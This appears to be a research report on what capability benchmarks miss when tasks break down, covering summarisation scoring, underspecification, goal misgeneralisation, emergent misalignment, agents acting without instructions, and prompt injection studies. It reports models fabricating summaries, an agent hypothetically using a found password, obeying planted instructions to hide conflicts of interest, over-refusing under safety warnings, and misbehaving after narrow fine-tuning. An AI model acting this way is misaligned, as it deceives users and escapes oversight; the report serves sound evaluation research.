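# What capability evaluations tell us about AI behaviour when a task breaks down

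## What a capability score measures and how a task can break down

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can do a task when the task is properly set and the system is trying. Developers and outside researchers run these tests on mathematics, programming, question answering, summarising and many other tasks. They usually give the system a fixed set of items, called a benchmark, and report the share it gets right or its average mark. Companies cite the results when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. In real use, however, a file may be empty, a tool may stop responding, or two instructions may conflict. The score does not directly measure how the system behaves in these cases, and it is not obvious how well the score predicts that behaviour.

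Summarising is a good first example because its purpose is familiar and researchers have been scoring machine-written summaries automatically for more than twenty years.

### How researchers score a summary

One family of methods compares the machine's summary with a person's summary of the same document. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the best-known of these measures, which count the words, word pairs and word sequences that the two texts share. Scores run from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the score is the share of words in the human summary that also occur in the machine's. Suppose the human summary is "The council rejected the budget". A machine summary that reads "The council approved the budget" matches four of the five words and scores 0.8, although it is false. "Councillors voted down the spending plan" is true but scores 0.2. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*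 (2025) warns that overlap measures miss differences of meaning and mark down correct paraphrases.

The human summaries also have defects. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found noise in 4.19% of the test portion of CNN/DM, a widely used collection of news articles. The noise included links to other articles, placeholder text and stray HTML in the reference summaries. A model that wrote a clean summary of such an article would presumably lose marks for leaving the noise out.

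A second family of methods checks the machine's text directly against the source, without comparing it to a human summary. A summary is faithful if the source supports it, and a hallucination is content that the source does not support. Usually, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence gets a 1 or a 0, the summary gets the lowest of these scores, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of answers to requests about long documents, applies the same rule to claims. Three language models judge the responses. Each judge's score is the share of responses in which it finds no ungrounded claim, and the benchmark score before adjustments is the average of the three.

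The people whose labels serve as the standard for these automatic checks may not themselves follow the strict rule that a summary is only as faithful as its worst sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence on four benchmarks, then tested whether the human label for the whole summary behaved more like the minimum of those judgements or their mean. The mean fitted better with all five judges on two benchmarks and with three of the five on the other two. This statistical evidence is uneven, but a manual check supports it. An annotator reread 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had labelled "faithful", and confirmed that 61 contained errors. A summary labelled faithful can therefore still contain an invented sentence, and a model may need only one to hide a gap in a damaged document.

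Researchers also ask human or machine judges to mark several qualities at once. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave crowd workers six summaries of each document, one by a person and five by models current in early 2026. The workers marked each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked the six. They ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still got higher marks than the humans for coherence, so a summary can be more fluent without having better content. The pattern was much the same when the five models judged the summaries, with none scoring its own.

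That agreement is unreliable, so a published score depends partly on the scorer. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two language models judged the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested scoring methods on short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews. Plain word overlap beat most of the trained metrics on this unfamiliar material, and the model judges consistently reported too many errors or too few, depending on the model.

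### What the tests take for granted

Whatever the method, the test presupposes that there is a real document, that it is the one the reader meant, that the reader wants a summary of it, and that nothing in the text calls for some other response. A letter in a pile of customer complaints would call for another response if its writer reported a smell of gas.

Benchmark builders have had to decide how to handle models that sometimes decline a task. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a public leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarise. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier version, which left out articles with objectionable content because models might refuse to summarise them, and counted replies of five words or fewer as refusals. In the later version,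 Vectara tells every model to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" if the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. It computes the hallucination rate only over the articles the model summarised and publishes the share summarised separately, so a model cannot lower its rate unnoticed by skipping hard articles.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), by contrast, includes a second version of FACTS Grounding in which judges check both whether a response is grounded in the source and whether it sufficiently addresses the request. A response that doesn't sufficiently address the request counts as inaccurate in the final score, however well grounded it is. The rule is meant to penalize evasive answers that are faithful to the source only because they commit to nothing, but it could also penalize a model that declined for a good reason.

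So a refusal is either left out of the main figure or counted as a failure. Both choices are sensible if every document in the set is sound, since a refusal is then always a shortcoming. But neither distinguishes a model that refuses correctly from one that refuses wrongly. Making that distinction requires documents that the test's builder knows to be broken.

### Capabilities and propensities

Even when the documents are sound, a score does not fully capture what people want to know. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) develop a fuller argument using the philosophical notion of a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions. An intact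 wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. On their account, a capability has the same structure. Calling a system good at arithmetic is a claim about what it would do with problems of various kinds, most of which nobody will ever give it. A test result shows the disposition only in the few cases that somebody tried.

They write the disposition as a conditional probability, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour of interest, π is the features of the context that affect it, and θ is the properties of the system. To measure the disposition, an experimenter holds the system fixed, varies π step by step, and records how the probability of v changes. For arithmetic, π might include how many steps the problem has and how many digits are in each number. The result is a curve, or a surface if there are several features, which a benchmark average reduces to one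 number.

They compare this to someone trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. He dips in several marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. Five of the eight indicators react, so he announces that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number has some value, because hotter tea would make more of the indicators react. But it depends on which indicators he happened to have, and he can't use it to say anything about tea outside the range he tried.

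The argument is compatible with the ordinary use of benchmarks, within limits. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the average score on a representative sample of problems converges on the expected success rate for more problems of the same sort. A firm whose documents resemble the benchmark's can therefore use the score to estimate how good its summaries will be. But it can't extrapolate from the score to cases that differ in a feature the benchmark never varied, and benchmarks usually don't vary whether the document is there at all.

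How a system responds to a missing document depends largely on its propensities, meaning how strongly it tends towards particular kinds of behaviour in given conditions. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally contrast what a subject can do with what it tends to do. They supply test items for 28 propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give a view without the necessary information or to answer like an expert when one is not. A summariser that describes a report it never received shows something close to this tendency. They also cite the study that introduced the formal model behind their battery, which found that measures of propensity affected the prediction of performance on question sets where the passage lacked the answer to half the questions.

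In Voudouris and colleagues' narrower usage, a capability varies with the demands of a task and a propensity varies with its incentives, such as a user's apparent need or signs that someone is watching. An empty file is not difficult in the ordinary sense, and calling it an incentive is a stretch. But they allow that context may vary in other ways that matter, such as prompt ambiguity and the availability of tools. These are close to the conditions under which tasks break down.

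Ability still affects how a model responds to a broken task. A model must notice that a contract stops in the middle of clause 14 before it can say so, and some models will be better at noticing than others. A model that responds badly may have missed the problem, or seen it and carried on anyway, and often the output alone will not show which.

### Four kinds of frame break

In this report, a task frame is the set of assumptions someone setting a task makes about what the input is, which tools work, what counts as done, and what is permitted. A frame break occurs when at least one of these assumptions is false.

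A task that has broken down is different from one that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases on which a system was trained or tested. Vectara's newer dataset includes a passage from a technical manual on a processor's boot pins. A model may have met few texts like it, but the passage can be summarised, so the task has not broken down. Empty files are very common in computing, and a model may have met many of them in training, but a summarising task still breaks down when the file is empty because there is nothing to summarise. The two problems often occur together because benchmark builders remove broken items, which makes a broken item unlike anything in the test.

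Frame breaks fall into four kinds. The examples are invented unless a source is named.

The most common breakdown in document work is probably an input that isn't what the task assumed. For example, a clerk uploads a file called "annual report", but the system receives the text of a login page, or only two of the report's forty pages. A good response describes the text the system received, rather than using the file name and general knowledge of annual reports to invent a plausible summary in which revenue rose and challenges remain.

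Sometimes a task cannot be done even though the input is sound. A manager may ask for the three reasons the board gave for closing a plant when the minutes record only the decision, or two tests may require different outputs from the same function for the same input. Researchers build such cases deliberately and call them impossible tasks. No legitimate solution exists, so any success the system reports must come from a shortcut or a fabrication. This makes the tasks easy to score, because nobody has to judge the quality of the answer.

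In the next kind of breakdown, the permitted way to do a task is blocked but a forbidden way is open. This requires an agent, meaning a system that can act as well as write. For example, an agent is asked to summarise a file in a shared folder, but the server denies it access. A nearby settings file contains an administrator's password. The agent could still finish the task by using the password, and the summary might be excellent. On a test that marked only the summary, an agent that used the password would score higher than one that stopped and asked for access.

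Finally, the instructions may be ambiguous or may conflict. Vectara's leaderboard caps summaries at 20 percent of the original's length. The cap is harmless for a long article, but for a twenty-word notice it leaves the model four words in which to be factual and complete, so the model cannot meet every requirement. It can break the cap, drop content, or use its answer to decline. This is the hardest of the four kinds to score because reasonable people would differ on which response is best. It is easier to agree on what is bad, such as dropping the one date that mattered without saying so.

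The kinds of breakdown overlap in some cases. Summarizing an empty file is also a task that cannot be done, and a denied login may leave it unclear what the user would have wanted. It helps a tester to identify which assumption failed, because that determines what a good response would look like.

### From a rate to a number of bad outcomes

Rare events matter in proportion to how often they come up and what happens when they do. For broken tasks the arithmetic is short:

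expected bad outcomes = number of tasks × share that break × rate of bad behaviour given a break

Suppose a hypothetical company summarises 100,000 documents a day, and 1,000 of them (1%) are broken in one of the ways above. Model A behaves badly on 2% of the broken documents, for instance by inventing a summary, and model B does so on 20%. The company would get 20 bad outputs a day from model A and 200 from model B. The two models may still have the same benchmark score, because the benchmark contains no broken documents.

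When some errors are much worse than others, the calculation should count each type of outcome separately and weight it by how bad it is. Suppose both models also make a serious mistake in 3% of the 99,000 sound documents (again an invented figure). Each then produces 2,970 faulty summaries a day from those documents. Compared with that number, 200 is not many, and the difference of 180 between A and B is small. This is correct as a count of errors, and for some uses a count is enough, but it treats all errors as equally bad. A reader who has the document can check a wrong date against it, but a confident summary of a document that never arrived gives the reader no sign that anything is missing. With agents the difference in severity can be much greater, because one use of somebody else's password may do more harm than several thousand clumsy sentences.

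The last factor also depends on how the documents are broken. Suppose A's 1,000 broken documents consist of 900 unreadable files, on which it behaves badly 1% of the time, and 100 sets of conflicting instructions, on which it does so 11% of the time. That gives 9 plus 11 bad outputs, the same total of 20 as before. If a new customer changes the mix to 500 of each, the total becomes 5 plus 55, or 60. Bad outputs triple even though the model, the number of documents and the share of broken ones stay the same. A single rate is therefore reliable only to the extent that the mix of breaks in the test matches the mix in use. It is safer to estimate a rate for each kind of break, multiply it by the number of documents broken in that way, and add up the results.

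Each factor comes from a different source. An operator can get the number of tasks from its logs. Estimating the share that break requires a sample of real traffic, and that share depends on the whole system around the model. For example, a filter that rejects empty files before they reach the model lowers the share without changing the model. Voudouris and colleagues make a related point with a glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are less fragile. Measuring the rate of bad behaviour requires a test made of broken tasks, and the result carries over to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

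## Why equal scores leave room for different behaviour

Training adjusts a model until it does well on the training cases, and a test then checks it on further cases of the same kind. Usually, many different parameter settings would do equally well on both but could produce different behaviour on other kinds of cases. The setting a developer gets may depend on something as trivial as the random numbers used to start training.

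D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test performance. They illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic that has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate

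β − 1/D

and the early case counts reveal only this difference. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, or that β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But the first implies that about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak, and the second that fewer than 5% do. A fitting procedure returns one pair or another according to where its search began, and early counts alone will not show that it chose badly. To break the tie, someone has to bring in information of a different kind, such as how long patients actually stay infectious.

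### Models that tie on the test set

In a large neural network, nobody can write down the set of solutions that score equally. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then gave each copy a stress test, a set of inputs that probes behaviour the ordinary test leaves out. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

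Most of the 56-point fall is common to all the copies, and it matters more to a user than the 2.4-point spread between them. But the spread shows that part of the stress-test result is specific to the individual copy. If every copy had failed alike, one could attribute the failure to the training data and expect the next model trained the same way to fail like the others.

The spread can be much larger in language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy now ranged from 0%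 to 66%, where guessing would get 50%. The lowest-scoring copies behaved as if one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words, a shortcut that works often enough on ordinary data to lower scores only slightly.

The copies seem to have learned different solutions rather than noisy versions of one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 copies by where their parameters lay. The copies that used the shortcut and those that used grammar fell into separate regions, and the parameter settings between those regions had higher error.

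D'Amour and colleagues also tested for gender stereotyping, which is closer to a propensity. They fine-tuned 100 copies of a larger BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured how strongly each copy associated professions with men or women. The copies were about equally accurate, with correlations between their ratings and human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure of stereotyping was only 0.21, so a copy's accuracy only weakly predicted how much it stereotyped.

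### An agent that keeps its skill and misses the coin

Outside its training data, an agent may skilfully carry out the wrong plan, whereas a classifier that goes wrong produces a wrong label. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the agent's failure goal misgeneralisation. They demonstrated it in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes instead of showing it correct answers.

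Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so collecting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. Testing the agent on more levels like these could not have shown which of the two it had learned to do. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. To find out what it was heading for, they made it possible to pass through the end wall. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times that it got there, so "keep going right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

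An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin had some influence, though not much.

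They define goal misgeneralisation as low reward together with

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is the path the agent took. The left side is the probability of that path averaged over agents with various possible goals, and the right side is its probability averaged over fixed rules that serve no goal. In a small grid world, one agent went to the place where its target had been during training. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that something goal-directed had produced this path. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the figure was 0.07. The first agent had kept its capability and the second had lost it, although both missed the target. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for anything large.

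Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the experiment, scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But somebody first had to notice that the coin was always at the end of the level. Similarly, a developer who has never thought about empty files will not add them to the training data.

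### Narrow training with broad effects

In CoinRun, the ambiguity was in the task the agent had learned. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a harmful request. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out, the fine-tuned model can still refuse such requests while misbehaving in more open-ended conversation, so a test made only of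 harmful requests might miss the change.

An obvious suspicion is that the fine-tuning simply damaged the model. Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark called EMERGE partly to check this. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and compared every result with the model it started from. The test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hallucination. They removed items from the training domain, so bad medical advice from a model trained to give it does not count. For each behaviour they computed

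Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the behaviour occurred before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it occurred afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because the rate has gone half of the remaining way to 100%.

Capability was measured separately, on three benchmarks that need no judge: multiple-choice knowledge questions, numerical reasoning, and instructions that a program can check. A result is flagged as potentially confounded if the average score on these benchmarks falls by more than five points while misbehaviour rises. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

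| Model | Shift in misbehaviour (Δ) | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Capability loss may explain part of the result for Ministral, which lost the most capability and shifted the most, but it does not explain the overall pattern. The two Gemma-3 models shifted by almost the same amount, although one lost nearly six points of capability and the other gained a little. Llama shifted more than either but lost less than two points. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly shifted. So the content of the answers mattered, not just the further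 training.

These figures could still miss some damage. The scoring leaves out incoherent answers, and the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 points, so its shift was measured only on the answers that were still coherent. A wrong factual answer may also come from lost knowledge. Each combination had a single training run, and language models judged the answers. The datasets were already known to cause the effect, so the study shows how far behaviour can shift while capability scores hold steady, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning shifts it.

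Models with the same misalignment score can behave differently, just as models with the same capability score can. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions that many earlier studies had used. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

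Chance seems to determine which of several equally scoring solutions each BERT copy reaches, but it is less clear that chance explains emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a solution that fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. Perhaps the procedure produces broad misalignment fairly reliably, at least on that data. Even so, a low error on the narrow task would not show whether the model had become misaligned elsewhere.

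### Acting without a task

Language agents can show the same ambiguity when the instruction is missing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 half-finished tasks from a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop. They replaced each task description with "xxxx" but kept everything else, including the record of earlier actions and the list of available ones. They told the model in the prompt that it could act or ask the user a question. Five models each gave ten responses to each task.

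All five models often acted. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, did so in 81.3% of responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the figures were 91.5%, 91.8% and 99.2%. It mattered a good deal whether the situation suggested a next step. For example, if the agent had just picked up a telephone and walked to a closed safe, the natural next step was to open the safe. GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time in household cases with such a cue, but 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or destination.

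Acting without the missing details is not always a mistake, since looking around may help with any goal. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, pick out the actions that depended on those details. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times. In 920 of those responses it explicitly acknowledged that the requirements were missing, and GPT-5.4 judged that all 920 actions depended on them. In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was not stated, reasoned that grey must be the required colour because it had itself just selected grey, and bought the curtains. In these responses, the models stated the problem and acted anyway. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.6-Sol recognised the problem, because it usually expressed no doubt but also returned very little written analysis.

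Liu and colleagues explain this by looking at what training rewards. Suppose a training example ends with the agent buying a product. A model can learn to predict the purchase by checking the product against the user's request, or it can learn to predict a purchase once all the options have been selected. Both reduce the training error on that example, but only the first depends on the request.

They looked for signs of the second route by fine-tuning seven open models on complete, correct task descriptions. As training went on, the models gave less attention to the words of the task and more to the current observation. Attention is the weight a model places on each earlier piece of text as it produces the next, and less attention to the task doesn't prove that the model has stopped using it. The researchers therefore replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong, and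 counted how often the model still took that action. In most settings, this became more common as training continued. Training a model to restate the task before acting did not eliminate the problem. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

Training the model to distinguish between similar tasks helped, much as moving a few coins did in CoinRun. The researchers measured the difference in how hard the recorded response was to predict under the original task and under a similar but different one, and penalised the model if that difference shrank during training. For Qwen3-8B, average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated unsuitable actions less often. Choosing the replacement tasks at random gave results close to those of ordinary training. These experiments support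 the explanation for small open models. We can only guess whether the same process produced GPT-5.6-Sol's behaviour, because nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its training.

A model can also respond to the form of a sentence instead of its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" The largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the unaltered wording. When the wording made sense but the pattern came from another subject area, the figure fell to 40%. If the model had only memorised which answer goes with which name, changing the pattern should have made little difference.

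The effect has limits. Random words in the same pattern got the original answer only 13% of the time. The training data also deliberately linked pattern to subject, and results for released models were mixed. On one sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from elsewhere, while Llama-4-Maverick barely changed on a sentence-inference task, falling from 84% to 81%. Still, a damaged instruction that no longer makes sense may keep its pattern, and that may be enough to get a normal-looking answer.

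### When accuracy does carry over

There is a serious case on the other side. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image classifiers, on data like their training data and on data that differed from it. Once they had rescaled accuracy to stretch out the ends of the range, the results usually fell close to a straight line:

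Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, is the rescaling, and a and b are constants for the pair of datasets. For 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of a standard image set, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variance. For satellite photographs from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Models lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the new data. Those that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) lists several other benchmark papers that found the same relation.

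The relation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues report that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that score better on familiar data score worse elsewhere.

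Despite this regularity, the ResNet copies' ordinary scores were poor predictors of their stress-test scores, partly because the copies covered such a narrow range. Miller and colleagues compared everything from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, while the 50 ResNets scored within a fraction of a point of one another. A trend can be strong across a wide range and nearly useless within a narrow one, just as age predicts height well across a whole school but hardly at all within one class. The trend may therefore be of little help to a buyer choosing between two leading models with similar scores.

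The regularity also concerns accuracy on a question that stays the same. A model shown photographs from a new source still has to recognise dogs, and whatever helps it do so in one collection will probably help in the other. The same probably goes for summarising news articles and technical manuals. But a model asked to summarise an empty file needs to respond differently, and skill at summarising is no particular reason to expect that it will. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would only have run past the coin more reliably if it had been better at dodging enemies.

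The choice of what to do may still correlate with accuracy across released models, for example because developers who train for one also train for the other. Whether capability and safety scores rise together has to be measured. The accuracy regularity could plausibly extend to noticing that a task is broken, since that is a recognition problem with a right answer. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash usually noticed the missing task in the shop and acted anyway.

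## Testing a summariser on documents that break its task

Benchmarks usually leave out broken documents, so evaluators have to make their own to test how a summariser handles them. The basic method is to alter intact documents in known ways and compare the model's responses to the altered and original copies.

### Building the test

The tester starts with documents that the model already summarises well. If the model garbles the original contract, a poor response to an altered copy is weak evidence that the alteration caused the problem. Some of the model's earlier successes will have been luck, so its average score will probably fall a little when it summarises the same documents again. The tester should therefore rerun the unaltered copies alongside the altered ones instead of relying on the old scores.

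Each altered copy of a document should break only one assumption, because if it had two changes, the tester couldn't tell which of them had affected the response. For example, a tester could make three altered copies of a hospital's report on a drug trial with 120 patients. In one, the results add up to 147 patients. Another contains a sentence telling AI systems to leave out who paid for the trial. In the third, a nurse mentions halfway down that the pharmacy is still sending out vials of the wrong strength. A fourth copy with an unimportant extra sentence, perhaps about the hospital car park, also helps, because any edit may change a model's response.

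The test is useful only if the model can detect the break. A summariser that can't search the web can't detect that a careful, consistent report describes a trial nobody ran, so the tester learns nothing from a summary that doesn't mention the problem.

The tester should decide which responses are acceptable before seeing any, because a fluent summary is easy to excuse afterwards. For an unaltered copy, the acceptable response is an ordinary summary with no warning; otherwise, a model could pass by warning about every document. In a new conversation, the tester can also ask a direct question about each altered document, such as whether the patient numbers agree. If the model answers correctly but didn't mention the problem in its summary, it was able to find the problem, at least when told where to look.

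The table shows invented results for two models. Each model summarised 100 reports in five versions, once per version.

| Version of the report | Acceptable response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Faithful summary, no warning | 96 | 96 |
| Dull sentence added | Faithful summary, no warning | 95 | 88 |
| Impossible patient numbers | Points out the mismatch | 40 | 71 |
| Instruction to omit the funder | Names the funder anyway | 90 | 61 |
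| Wrong-strength vials | Puts the danger near the top | 86 | 84 |

The models tie on the unaltered reports, and both average 72 on the three broken versions. But model A misses the impossible numbers in 60 reports, and model B omits the funder in 39. A journal that receives papers from strangers might prefer A, while a hospital checking its own staff's arithmetic might prefer B. Some of B's score of 71 on the impossible numbers may come from a general tendency to give warnings, since it also did worse when the only change was a sentence about parking. The two-point difference on the vials could easily be chance, because with 100 reports a result near 85% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

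Models also vary from run to run, so a few clean runs prove little. If n independent runs produce no bad response, the highest true rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is roughly 3/n, so a tester needs about 300 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. Few of the experiments on documents have close to that many for any one model.

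### Fabricated documents

The nearest experiment on fabricated documents is by one independent researcher. *The Confidence Vulnerability* (Phan, 2026) tested 17 configurations (models with particular settings) of chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models read two made-up pharmaceutical papers that disclosed their authors' financial conflicts of interest but contained an instruction to leave the details out of any summary. The control was an honest document that contained an instruction to preserve information that would help readers judge it. The main study had about 350 runs.

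When the user wrote only "please summarize", 12 of the 17 configurations followed the instruction to hide the conflicts. When the user asked "how trustworthy is it?", all 12 did better, though some disclosed only part of the information. Warnings helped less reliably. When the user said there might be a prompt injection and asked them to "summarize safely", four models from OpenAI and Google treated safety as a reason to withhold the details. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview, a small Google model, did worst on one paper under the strongest warning. On the honest document, a milder warning led it to refuse the harmless instruction in one of two runs.

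Some models evidently had an ability they did not use while summarising. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant left out the conflicts without saying so, then offered to assess the paper's trustworthiness separately. Gemini 3 Flash Preview called the instruction a "jailbreak" in its written reasoning but followed it anyway.

Phan then ran about 251 more tests on five of the models, varying the wording of the instruction but keeping the paper the same. The wording mattered a good deal, with Claude Haiku 4.5 following one style of instruction in 20 of 20 runs and another in 7 of 20. The trustworthiness question produced full disclosure in 20 of 20 runs with ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, 19 of 20 with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 10 of 10 with Haiku. (These add up to 49 of 50, but the abstract gives the total as 39 of 40.) Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the least capable model in the follow-up, judged the fabricated papers trustworthy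 in all 11 runs, so the question seems to help only if the model can spot what is wrong.

The evidence for individual models is weak. Most conditions in the main study had only two runs, and two models that caught the instruction in a single early run did not catch it reliably in later runs. Phan used the companies' consumer apps, where the underlying model can change without notice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both fabricated papers, classified the responses and was one of the models tested. The contrast between the two questions is better supported, because it was large and the follow-up reproduced it in three models.

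The study also combines two ways of breaking the task, because each fabricated paper contained an instruction. The figure of 12 in 17 mainly measures obedience to that instruction, and a model could disclose every conflict without suspecting that the paper was fake. Phan reports that no configuration doubted the named authors and most overlooked dates in the future. The one model that tried to check an author invented an identification. Testing a genuine paper with the same instruction would help separate the two effects, and Phan lists this among the experiments still to do.

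Phan compared the results with the models' general capability, but not with their summarisation scores, and found no clear pattern under the plain request. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 followed the instruction in both papers, while the small Gemini model caught it in one of them. With two runs per model, Phan could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Capability may matter more under the trustworthiness question, where only the weakest model failed completely.

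### Documents that contain instructions

Phan's embedded instructions are an example of indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a document, e-mail or web page to make a model do something its user did not ask for. A summariser is supposed to only report on the document and to take instructions from the user. But it receives the document and the user's request as text, and has to work out which parts to obey.

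*LongPIBench* (2026) measured this on several tasks, including summarising e-mail, and counted an attack as successful if the model carried out the planted task. With no attack in the e-mail, the output met the attacker's goal 0% to 2% of the time. This control matters because an ordinary summary may happen to contain what the attacker wanted. With an attack, the small open model Qwen3-8B carried out the planted task 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of attack. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so at most 3% of the time for five types and 69% of the time for a sixth. Its average over the six would be about 13%, which doesn't match its rate for any type. GPT-4.1 showed almost the same pattern.

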